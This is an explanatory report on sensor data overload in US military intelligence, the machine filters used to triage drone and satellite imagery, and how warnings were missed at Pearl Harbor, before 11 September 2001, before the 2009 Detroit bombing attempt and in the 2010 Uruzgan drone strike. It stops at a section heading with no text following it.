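# Sensor data overload in military intelligence and the machine filters used to manage it

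## Why militaries collect more than they can review

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an adversary or an area, from sensors and other sources, and getting it to decision-makers. The sensors include drone cameras, imaging satellites, and receivers that intercept radio and telephone traffic. Since 2001 the United States has added such sensors much faster than it has trained people to examine what they record, and a large part of the recordings goes unexamined. Soldiers and officials call this data overload. Their main response has been software that scans the recordings first and selects parts for a human analyst to review.

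### One video feed, from the aircraft to the ground commander

A single drone camera takes many people to run. RAND's *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a nonprofit research institution's study for the US Air Force, describes how this was done in about 2011.

A crew near the war zone launches the aircraft, a Predator or the larger Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, or at another base in the United States, then take control over a satellite link. The sensor operator points the camera where the "customer", usually the commander of a ground unit, wants it. The camera produces full-motion video, continuous footage of a small area, at 30 frames per second in colour or infrared. The narrow view is usually compared to looking through a soda straw.

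The video then enters the Air Force Distributed Common Ground System, a worldwide network of ground stations under a wing headquartered at Langley, Virginia. RAND counted about a dozen main stations; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Signal in the Noise* put the whole network at 27 sites. There the video goes through processing, exploitation and dissemination, which the military abbreviates as PED. Processing turns the incoming signal into something an analyst can use, such as a picture with a time and place attached. In exploitation, analysts work out what the picture shows. One imagery analyst watches the feed continuously, a second person exchanges messages with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit, and a supervisor oversees both. Official standards called for seven people per feed, but the stations usually managed with three or four. Dissemination delivers their findings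 to the unit that needs them, mostly by typing into a chat room while the event is still going on, with a written report afterwards as a record.

A camera recording at 30 frames per second captures about 2.6 million frames a day. The ground station sends out only chat messages, some still images and a report.

### How collection outgrew the analysts

Watching an area around the clock takes many people. The Air Force counts its drones in combat air patrols, each with enough aircraft to keep one over an area 24 hours a day. RAND estimated that fully staffing one patrol took up to 192 people, 30 of them video analysts, after accounting for shifts, leave and illness. By the time of that estimate, US forces were collecting more than 10,000 hours of video a month over Afghanistan and Iraq. Just fourteen cameras running continuously would produce about that much, and the Air Force was aiming for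 50 patrols, later 65.

Giving each analyst more screens does not help much. RAND revisited experiments from the early 1970s in which A. H. Tickner and colleagues tested closed-circuit television for British prisons by showing observers staged footage with occasional suspicious incidents. Observers with one screen caught every incident. With four or nine screens they caught 83 to 84 percent and raised more false alarms, and with sixteen they caught 64 percent or fewer. Attention also declined over time. In one test, the detection rate fell from 71 percent to 62 percent in the second hour.

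Intelligence analysts have to describe what they see, whereas the prison observers only had to press a button when something looked wrong. A 1999 briefing from the US government's imagery agency, *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value*, cited British studies in which viewers extracted 30 percent of the available intelligence when watching footage in real time. The shortfall therefore existed before the wars that followed 2001, which multiplied it.

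Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, said in a 2009 speech that the military would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", which became a slogan for the problem (quoted in Wilson and Patel, 2015, *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics*). New wide-area cameras were about to let one aircraft supply dozens of separate views. The Air Force had fewer than 60 views to watch at the time and expected about 3,900 by 2015. RAND calculated that, at 30 analysts per view, this would require 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force. RAND called this a fictitious "scare number" and noted that the smaller crews in actual use would halve it, but the Air Force could not have supplied even half that many analysts.

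According to RAND, Air Force analysts had to watch all the drone video that came in. Most of the neglected video was elsewhere, some of it in archives and some from smaller tactical drones. Wilson and Patel, writing about the Army, reported that live missions left too few analysts to review recordings, so most video stayed untouched and commanders had to assume that many targets had been missed. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Pentagon's intelligence office told a panel covered by C4ISRNET (2017) that the smaller tactical drones had the fewest analysts.

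In 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's new programme to apply AI to drone video, said that for the first time he could remember, the shortfall was more in exploitation than in aircraft. *Drones to Get New AI Algorithms Under Project Maven* (Beinart, 2017) reports that he said that autumn that about 20 analysts working 24 hours could exploit only 6 to 12 percent of the data from one wide-area sensor. That percentage applies to the wide-area sensor and is a poor guide to ordinary drone video.

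The gap looks even wider for satellites. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. At that rate, keeping up would require about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, has over 15,000 geospatial staff of all kinds, its deputy director told Congress (Markham, 2026). The Maxar estimate came without any working, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude, but that is enough to show that there is more imagery than analysts can review.

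Recent official figures point the same way, although they measure volume and say nothing about how much a person looks at:

- NGA stored more than 290 petabytes in one commercial cloud in 2025, according to its then director in Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*.
- One NGA web service delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025, by Markham's count. Whitworth had given the identical figure for 2024, so one should not lean on it too hard.
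- The volume of data that NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, the current director told Congress in Bredenkamp (2026).
- The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites, added over 200 satellites in two years, its director said in Scolese (2026), in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*.

A backlog figure would be more useful than any of these, but CSIS notes that precise data on the military's position before Maven is not public.

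### Three problems that go by the name of overload

So far, "overload" has meant too much material to watch. People also use the word for two other problems, and solving one of the three can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Analysts can be short of time because their data sits in systems that do not connect. Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled in a March 2026 interview that before tools like Maven, analysts spent "like 3 percent" of their time analysing and 97 percent getting the data together. CSIS, which quotes him, describes people consulting printouts from terminals in different places. His figure is a recollection and nobody seems to have measured it, but Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018), in *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, describe the same problem: too many formats, too many inaccessible systems and no common structure. They note that analysts can have too much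 data to search and still be able to reach too little of it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2026 that people used to move detections by hand across "about eight or nine systems" between finding a target and acting on it. A program that picks out trucks in video does not solve this problem, but shared formats and a common map would help even if the software recognised no objects.

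The remaining problem is that too many messages reach one person who has to act. In early 2010 Deptula said the Air Force would have to send many of the new video feeds straight to ground troops to avoid overwhelming its intelligence centres, according to Infowarrior's *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*, a repost of a news article. That shifts work from analysts to soldiers. The following month, Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010) reported a warning that data was flooding towards the front and that the troops there had to process it.

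Automatic filters can also add to this last problem. A detection is a software output indicating that an object, change or pattern of interest is present. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA was getting millions of detections a day and using more AI to sift them. He also described an Army goal for units to make a thousand high-quality targeting decisions in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. One person would have 3.6 seconds per decision, while ten people dividing the work would have 36 seconds for each.

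### Collect less, hire more, search later, or filter

Collecting less has had little support. RAND saw no sign that ground commanders' demand for video was falling, and cameras cost little compared with the aircraft that carry them. Nobody knows in advance which hour of footage will matter, so anyone who proposes switching off a sensor faces the objection that it might have caught something. Weinbaum and Shanahan came closest to questioning the habit when they wrote that more collection does not necessarily mean more or better intelligence, but they still recommended machine learning.

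Hiring could not keep pace with collection. Robert Cardillo, NGA's director in 2017, told C4ISRNET in *Intel officials pin high hopes on automation, artificial intelligence* that he was sending a significant part of his analysts into dark rooms to look at monitors, and that he could not double their number as more sensors arrived. Shanahan said in Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* that adding even 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible on the available budget. That many would have made little difference anyway, given RAND's figure of 117,000.

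The services stored video for later, and still do. Weinbaum and Shanahan compare the practice to keeping all the hay in the hope that every needle will eventually be in it. Wilson and Patel explain that an analyst could look up recordings by place or time, but then had to watch all of them to find anything. If nobody has described what a video contains, storing it delays the viewing without reducing it. An archive also doesn't help a patrol that needs an answer immediately.

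The remaining option was to filter by machine. An extra hour of video then takes computing time, which the Pentagon can buy, instead of an hour of a trained person's attention. The same software can run on live feeds and archives, and its labels make the archives searchable. In 2012, RAND recognised that software could monitor the feeds and call an analyst only to the segments of interest. But it judged the technology unready and said the speed and accuracy required were not yet fully understood. In the meantime, it proposed reorganising the people so that crews would cover an area together instead of one aircraft each, and supervisors could triage the data, choosing what to review first and what to leave until later or never review.

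In a follow-up study, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) examined what video analysts needed, which tools might meet those needs, and how ready the tools were. They recommended using software to focus analysts on the significant frames, and building it for specific targets and environments. For the near term they favoured simple techniques such as background subtraction, in which software builds up a picture of the unchanging scene and removes it from each frame, leaving whatever has moved or appeared. On a drone, the software must line the frames up first because the camera is also moving. They also wanted standard tests against "truthed" data, meaning recordings in which people have already established what is there.

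Machine filtering is now routine. Markham told Congress in March 2026 that automated change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition do about 30 percent of NGA's basic analytic work, though he did not define "basic". In signals intelligence, the National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts with sifting that now takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). NGA was running its models over imagery 80 percent faster than a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *NGA's Latency For Imagery Improves But More Data Requires More Compute*, but Whitworth warned that growing data could reduce the gain unless the agency bought more computing power.

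### What a filter passes on and what it leaves out

Most of these filters work by scoring. Suppose an analyst is looking for one type of truck in 1,000 short video clips, and 20 of the clips show it. The software gives every clip a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the truck is there. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software shows a clip to the analyst. Here is what two choices might produce, with invented numbers:

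| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips shown to the analyst | 50 | 200 |
| Shown, with the truck | 15 | 19 |
| Shown, without it (false alarms) | 35 | 181 |
| Not shown, with the truck (misses) | 5 | 1 |
| Recall | 15 of 20 = 75% | 19 of 20 = 95% |
| Precision | 15 of 50 = 30% | 19 of 200 = 9.5% |
| Clips nobody looks at | 950 | 800 |

Recall is the share of relevant items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. With a given piece of software, lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, so the analyst spends more time reviewing. In this example, finding four more trucks means reviewing 150 more clips. A better model can improve both recall and precision, but somebody still has to choose its threshold.

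False alarms are easier to see than misses. An analyst who watches the 50 clips can count the 35 false alarms and will probably complain about them, but the five misses are among the 950 clips that no person opens. A unit that judges its software only by what appears on the screen can therefore measure its precision but has to guess at its recall. To estimate recall, somebody has to review material that the filter rejected, or run the filter on recordings whose contents people already know. This is the practical reason for the truthed data that Cordova and colleagues asked for.

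Staffing also affects the threshold. If the team has time to review 50 clips in a shift, it sets the threshold at 0.8, no matter how serious missing a truck might be.

NGA's director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has described a division of labour in which AI handles volume, speed and pattern recognition while humans stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" (*AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, Breaking Defense, 2026). Choosing which clips deserve a human look is also a decision, and it comes first. It could fall to the engineer who chose the training examples, the office that accepted the software, or the supervisor who raised the threshold on a busy night, and the analyst at the screen may not know which of them made it or what threshold they picked. In the example, five clips showing the truck scored below 0.8, and the only human judgment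 applied to them was the choice of that threshold.

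## How warnings were missed among other reports, from Pearl Harbor to Detroit

People sorted intelligence long before software did, and they still do much of the sorting. A translator picks which recording to play first. A duty officer decides whether a phone call justifies waking a general. An office draws up a distribution list, and anyone left off it may never learn that a report exists. Like machine filtering, this triage leaves some material that no one reviews. Usually no one goes back through it unless there is a surprise attack to investigate. The resulting inquiries are some of the best records of what human filters miss.

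### Pearl Harbor and the idea of noise

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and achieved complete surprise. For decades Americans argued over whether the commanders had been negligent or President Roosevelt had deliberately let it happen. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) offered another explanation. A RAND analyst, she used only public documents, but the National Security Agency (NSA) still held up the book for five years, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

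Wohlstetter argued that the government had plenty of relevant information but could not tell which parts mattered. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy intention, and "noise" for the surrounding material that points elsewhere or nowhere. The volume of information was only part of the problem. Japan also invaded South-East Asia that week, so even an accurate report of troopships heading there was noise to anyone trying to foresee a raid on Hawaii.

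The best source was Magic, the American name for decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. In messages sent in November, Tokyo gave its negotiators a deadline, and in early December it ordered embassies to destroy their codes. Readers in Washington rightly concluded that a break in relations was close. But the Japanese navy had not told the diplomats its plans, so the messages did not name Hawaii as a target. The order to destroy codes was also ambiguous, since an embassy might burn them because it expected to close. To keep the codebreaking secret, Washington showed Magic to a small circle that did not regularly include the commanders in Hawaii.

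On 24 September, in a message that looks damning now, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The Army had a translation by 9 October. A bomber crew would want such a grid, but Tokyo was also asking about ship movements at Manila, Panama and ports on the US west coast. Some officers thought the grid was a way to shorten the consulate's reports, and nobody forwarded the message to the fleet's commander.

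The last warning came at 7:02 on the morning of the attack, when two privates at Opana, a mobile radar post in northern Oahu, detected a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They phoned the information centre, where an inexperienced lieutenant knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California on a similar bearing. He told them not to worry. The attack began less than an hour later. The lieutenant had only one alarming report to assess and a reasonable explanation for it, so this was not a case of overload.

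There was also information in what the Americans did not hear. The Japanese carriers had stopped using their radios, and naval intelligence took this to mean that they were in home waters, as it had concluded during earlier silences. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the case with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. They concluded that the silence carried considerable information. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the carriers are on their way to attack. Silence is 90 percent likely if they are and 30 percent likely if they are not. The chance of an attack, given silence, is then

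0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14 percent.

That is still unlikely, but with a fleet at stake it might justify sending out more patrol planes. The clue was the absence of reports, so sorting incoming reports faster would not have helped.

These clues were hard to read mostly because of what people already believed. According to the summary of the book in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, earlier alarms had come to nothing, and American planners doubted that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. A. R. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, a once-confidential CIA article, emphasises national stereotypes and wishful thinking. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The Army's commander in Hawaii prepared for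 sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also exposed them to bombing.

Disbelief was therefore the main reason the warnings were missed at Pearl Harbor. Restricted distribution was the second, since the people in Hawaii might have interpreted the grid message differently. Volume mattered least, because the codebreakers were handling dozens of messages a day, a modest load by later standards.

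### Two messages from 10 September 2001

The day before al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the NSA intercepted two conversations in Arabic. In one, a speaker said "The match begins tomorrow", and in the other, a different person said "Tomorrow is zero hour", CNN (2002) reported. The NSA did not have them translated until 12 September. *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002) reports that the speakers were in Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia, and that the intercepts were ranked "high priority" but not "top priority", which put them behind other material.

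The agency's director, Lieutenant General Michael Hayden (2002), told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that NSA could not report the messages earlier because of the processing involved. He said staff have to establish who is talking and in which language, and a single conversation may include several. They may also have to process calls in batches and decide whether to review the oldest or the newest first. Hayden asked whether that order had changed at 8:46 on the morning of 11 September, when the first aircraft struck. If it had, staff might have translated the messages even later without the attack.

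Volume does explain such a queue. NSA shed about a third of its staff in the 1990s while the world's international telephone traffic grew from 38 billion to over 100 billion minutes a year, by Hayden's figures, so traffic per employee roughly quadrupled. This is only a rough measure of NSA's workload, because the agency never collected all of those calls.

It is much less clear that a prompt translation would have changed anything. The messages did not specify a target, place or method. Hayden pointed out that the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Massoud had been killed the day before, so people in the region had something else to talk about. That summer NSA had reported more than 30 warnings that something was imminent, and he said that none of them matched a later attack. An official told CBS News' *9/10 Message* that the two intercepts would not have caused alarm even if translated the same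 day. Officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but the wording of the messages supports their claim.

Hayden's count of false alarms is open to argument, because some of the 30 warnings may have been early reports of the plot that succeeded in September 2001. The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), by the two congressional intelligence committees, found that information about al-Qaeda's intention to strike US interests rose significantly that spring and summer. But it also found that none of the intelligence identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks, so no one could have used the warnings to decide which day to ground the airlines.

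So volume probably delayed the translation, but the delay probably did not decide the outcome. A judgment about relevance seems to have done more harm. US intelligence had learned that someone called "Khaled", at an unknown location, was in contact with a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The Joint Inquiry found that it did not report some of this information because it judged the material unrelated to terrorism. It established only after the attacks that the caller was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, and that he had been living in the United States.

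### The Detroit attempt of 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a hidden explosive on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. The device caught fire without exploding, and people on board restrained him. He was acting for al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the network's branch in Yemen. About two weeks later, a White House review (2010) concluded that the government had held enough information to potentially disrupt the plot.

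On 18 November, five weeks before the flight, his father went to the US embassy in Abuja. The Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), a heavily redacted study led by a former deputy director of the CIA, gives the most detailed account of the visit. The father said that his son had fallen under the influence of religious extremists and planned to stay in Yemen for seven years. He brought copies of his son's passports, but he did not call his son a terrorist and could not name the extremists.

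Other pieces were already in government files or arrived over the following weeks:

| Piece of information | Who had it | Why nobody joined it to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The father's full account, with biographical details | CIA, in a draft report | CIA did not send the report out until after the attack |
| A short cable about the son's possible ties to extremists | State Department, FBI, Homeland Security, National Counterterrorism Center | The center opened a basic record and did no further research |
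| His valid US visa | State Department | An officer misspelled his surname in the search |
| Reports with part of his name and some biographical details | NSA, with access for analysts at CIA and the center | Searches on his name missed them |
| A report of an unnamed AQAP associate who planned to travel to the US or UK | Several agencies, after the center raised it on 1 December | It gave no details to search for |

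CIA headquarters searched for Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's name in a system that contained only the CIA's own traffic and found nothing. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center searched a database that contained the key reports, but its search was too limited to find them, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010). A State Department officer missed his visa because the name searched was missing one letter. The officer could have searched by passport number or used a "fuzzy" search, which allows for variant spellings, but did neither.

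The tools made such failures likely. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had created to combine terrorism intelligence, had access to more than 28 databases, most requiring a separate log-on. The Intelligence Community Review Panel found that users usually had to know in advance which words to look for. They could not search for everyone who had both possible links to AQAP and a US visa. Yet the panel thought searching for "Umar Farouk" and "Nigeria" would have narrowed the reports to a manageable number.

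The draft CIA report is a simpler case. It contained the father's information but was not sent for weeks. In a similar way, an analyst's note about a school in Minab, Iran, later failed to reach a US target database.

Nobody was responsible for the whole case, either. CIA's watchlisting officers assumed that colleagues had already searched for incriminating information, and saw their job as formatting the nomination. Officers at the National Counterterrorism Center relied on the CIA to have done the analysis. The Terrorist Screening Center, which made the final decision, relied mainly on the file it received. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, had written that surprise includes dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018)). When senators asked the National Counterterrorism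 Center about this, it replied that no agency had sole responsibility for connecting such reports.

The Senate committee listed fourteen points of failure. Grouped by type, they are:

- **Distribution and access.** CIA did not send reports to all its relevant offices and held back key reporting until after the attack. A wrongly configured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from reports that the FBI had.
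- **Searching.** A CIA regional division did not search other databases, the Counterterrorism Center's name search was too limited, and the National Counterterrorism Center's watchlisting office looked no further than the nomination.
- **Connecting reports.** Analysts at both centers failed to link what they had, and analysts failed to connect and pass on reports that partly identified him.
- **Visa and watchlist decisions.** The State Department did not revoke the visa, nobody put him on a watchlist, and NSA did not nominate him on the strength of partial information.
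- **Collection and priorities.** NSA did not pursue some chances to collect more, and analysts concentrated on AQAP's threat to Americans in Yemen and neglected its threat to the United States.

The committee treated the volume of data as context rather than listing it as a separate failure. Officials told the committee that the relevant reports had been among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more pressing. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr added that analysts had struggled to fit searching into their daily workloads. The former chairs of the 9/11 Commission gave volume more weight and described the agencies as "awash with data", according to ASIS International's *Mass of Data, Analysis Failures Main Culprits of Christmas Day Attack* (2010). The review panel also thought that Wohlstetter's account of noise fitted the Detroit case better than the popular phrase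 "connect the dots", since thousands of messages were arriving each day.

The searches are a reason to doubt that volume was the main cause. A search of a system without the key message would have returned nothing however few other messages were in it, and a computer can look up a correctly spelled name among millions as easily as among hundreds. Separated databases and poor search tools contributed most to the failure in this case. Unclear responsibility contributed nearly as much, because it explains why everyone accepted an empty result. Volume made both problems worse by making it harder to check again.

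The White House concluded that poor information sharing had not contributed to the failure, which seems to contradict the Senate's list. It said the analysts and watchlisting staff who needed the information had permission to see it. Most of them did, but permission to search 28 databases is of limited use to an analyst who doesn't know which one to search.

### Hindsight, inevitable failure and specific warning

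All of these inquiries share the weakness of hindsight. The investigators knew that Abdulmutallab had carried a bomb and worked backwards from him, but the officials who searched for his name beforehand did not know that it would matter more than the others they were checking. The panel admitted that isolating the reports and laying them out in order makes detection look easier than it was. A fairer test would be to give analysts everything that arrived in, say, the first week of December 2009, without telling them the outcome, and ask them to choose the ten most urgent leads. They might include the unnamed traveller but might well leave out the father's warning, given how many worried relatives and vague tips an agency hears from.

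Some of these failures were mistakes even when judged without hindsight, though. Searching the wrong system for a name is a mistake whether or not the person later boards a plane with a bomb, and so is leaving a finished draft unsent. Pearl Harbor involved fewer errors of this kind. Most of the mistakes in 1941 were in interpretation, so the objection about hindsight is stronger there.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failure is unavoidable. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less on analysts overlooking data. This fits 1941 fairly well but not Detroit, where nobody had produced a correct estimate for a leader to reject. The decisions that mattered there were routine, such as which database to search. Detroit does support Betts's warning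 that the usual remedies create new problems while solving old ones.

Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, disputes the noise explanation more directly in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compares failures with successes, which most studies of surprise leave out, and finds that a warning must be specific enough to act on and decision-makers must be willing to listen. He contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his carriers waiting. On this view, even with better sorting in 1941, the warnings would still have been too vague to act on.

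Dahl's argument is persuasive for the September 2001 intercepts, which would have been vague even if they had been given top priority. For Detroit, the two explanations overlap. No single report named a man, a plot and a route into the country, but the reports together might have come close, and only sorting and searching could have brought them together. How much a better filter can help therefore depends on whether the pieces of a specific warning have already been collected. If they haven't, agencies have to collect more intelligence or a different kind.

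Abdulmutallab might have boarded the plane even if analysts had combined the separate reports on him. Embassy officials had recommended putting him on the No Fly List, but CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center judged that the evidence justified only an entry in the general database of terrorist identities. The panel concluded that the government had enough information to nominate him for the list, but was less certain that the nomination would have succeeded under the criteria of the time. The Senate committee thought officials had interpreted those criteria too rigidly.

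After the attack, watchlist nominations "skyrocketed". The panel observed that warnings had become so common that the agencies risked creating their own noise problem. With more nominations, the agencies catch more dangerous people but also stop many more harmless travellers. An analyst makes the same trade-off by lowering a software threshold.

The panel proposed giving more of the sorting to computers. Software would assemble a file on each suspect from the available data, give the file a preliminary score against the watchlisting criteria, and send it to an analyst with the relevant parts highlighted. Such a system might well have matched the partial name to the full one, but it would still have scored Abdulmutallab against criteria that officials had just found too strict to catch him.

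## How people misread drone video in Uruzgan and Kabul

Before American air strikes in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 and in Kabul on 29 August 2021, trained people watched a few vehicles on live video for hours. Both times they mistook the occupants for attackers, and the strikes killed civilians. The conditions were almost the opposite of those before the Detroit attempt, when the pieces of the warning were in separate files and nobody saw them together.

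### From the drone's camera to the ground commander

The record is fuller for Uruzgan than for Kabul. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the Uruzgan strike for the US Army. The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript of the drone crew's conversations, which Cloud, Moore and Welsh published as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The geographer Derek Gregory later worked through McHale's redacted file on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

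What the camera recorded reached the officer who could order a strike in four steps:

1. A Predator drone filmed the vehicles. At Creech in Nevada, a mission intelligence coordinator sat with the pilot and the sensor operator and handled the chat messages.
2. At Hurlburt Field in Florida, video analysts known as screeners followed the same feed and sent their conclusions by chat to the coordinator, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, taken from a book by Andrew Cockburn.
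3. The coordinator read the messages aloud, and the pilot decided what to pass on by radio.
4. An air controller, an Air Force sergeant on the ground with a Special Forces team, took the pilot's calls and relayed them to the ground force commander, an Army captain.

The team had left behind a laptop that would have displayed the chat and could have shown the video, though with poor reception. The captain and his controller therefore saw neither, and the drone crew did not know they were describing the scene to people who could not see it.

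The video was poor and covered a narrow area. Gregory notes that the camera could follow a car and pick out a person standing apart, but could not follow one person within a group or show whether a figure was a man or a woman. Before dawn it recorded only heat. The sensor operator decided early on to follow the leading pickup, so the screeners usually saw only that truck and part of the next vehicle. The passengers in the pickup's open back were all men. The women and children were in the two vehicles behind, and although people watched the feed continuously, they hardly saw these passengers unless the convoy stopped. The crew debated, on and off for more than two hours, whether one of the vehicles was a Jeep, a Chevrolet or a Ford.

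Viewers then had to name the warm grey shapes they saw, and the usual term was "MAM", for military-aged male. The term presents guesses about sex and age as certain, and it also suggests a fighter. The air controller told McHale that it could cover a boy of 13. McHale recommended dropping the term because it "implies that all adult males are combatants", and General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, agreed.

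The rules for opening fire help to explain why the crew settled on such words. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues that the Americans needed three things to justify the strike: weapons, military-aged males without women and children, and movement that counted as "tactical manoeuvring" or "flanking". They searched the video for those three things. Holder argues that they had already decided a strike was desirable and judged each observation by whether it met the requirements, though he does not accuse them of knowingly mislabelling civilians. He acknowledges that he has only one case, but the timing supports him. At 5:03 the controller said he was "pretty sure" the rules allowed an attack, citing tactical manoeuvring, when all he had heard about the vehicles' movement was that they were heading roughly towards his village.

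Text chat removes still more information. In April 2011, a drone strike in Helmand province killed two American servicemen whom a crew had mistaken for insurgents. An analyst in Indiana had been watching three men fire their weapons. According to the Portland Press Herald, he typed that they were friendly, then "Disregard", then "Not friendlies", then that he could not tell who they were. He remained certain of the useful fact, that they were shooting away from the Marines. The coordinator and a trainee who read his messages thought the shots were going towards the Marines and asked him to check again. On a telephone, they might have heard which of his statements he was sure of.

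### Three and a half hours over Uruzgan

The Special Forces team, twelve men with about 50 Afghan police and soldiers, landed near the village of Khod at around 3 a.m. to look for a bomb factory. While they waited for daylight to begin the search, their radios picked up Taliban messages calling fighters together. Shortly before five, the crew of a gunship overhead spotted vehicles with their headlights on, five or six kilometres away.

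The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, most of them from the Hazara minority. They included men looking for work in Iran, students, shopkeepers and people with medical appointments. They were travelling together because they feared the Taliban. The controller called the vehicles "bad" before anyone had identified the people inside, and by 5:12 he was radioing that the Americans needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone associated with them.

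The screeners began reporting children about 25 minutes later. Gregory sets out the messages from the file, and the pilot's radio calls can be put beside them:

| Time | What the screeners typed | What the pilot radioed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | A child near one SUV, then two children | "Two possible children", together with a possible rifle |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the back of the SUV | "Potential use of human shields" |
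| From 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing about the screeners' view |
| About 7:38 | 21 MAMs, no females, two possible children; later, one adolescent | The same count, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

When the coordinator read out the first report, the sensor operator swore and said he doubted children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles, then added the word "possible". An intelligence sergeant later read the chat messages into the record without that word, although he also maintained that every call before the strike had been a "possible" one. The human-shields call may have reinterpreted the message about the man helping the child, or it may have come from a scuffle the crew thought it saw in the pickup. Either way, the pilot did not check with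 the screeners first.

At 7:38 the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about 12, again without asking the screeners in Florida, and the pilot passed on "early teens". The screeners went along with this and then cut their count to one adolescent, so they share some of the blame. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, so over two hours the description had changed from two children to one potential fighter.

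Reports of weapons grew. The pilot told McHale that the crew had seen long cylindrical objects perhaps 200 times, and then estimated that there were about 30 weapons. McHale counted three positive identifications in the whole period, possibly of the same weapon. Even three rifles among more than twenty men would prove very little in rural Afghanistan, where rifles are common. When no weapons were visible, the crew assumed that the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took that as a sign of the Taliban too. This is confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. By this point, the passengers could probably have done little that the crew would have counted in their favour.

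Just before seven, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned away to the west. The screeners wrote that the convoy seemed to be leaving. The coordinator replied that it might be flanking, meaning circling round to attack from the side, and the pilot never told the controller what the screeners thought. The pilot told McHale that assuming a flanking move was "the most conservative call" because it kept American troops safe. One of McHale's team, a former brigade commander, had always understood a conservative call to mean holding fire. The pilot was in effect setting a low threshold for declaring a threat. That is defensible when a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, but here it could kill everyone in three vehicles.

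People also disagreed about how soon the vehicles could reach the Americans. One of McHale's investigators estimated that the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the American position when the gunship found them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters fired. The captain thought they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. An officer in Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours.

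### The decision that did not reach the captain

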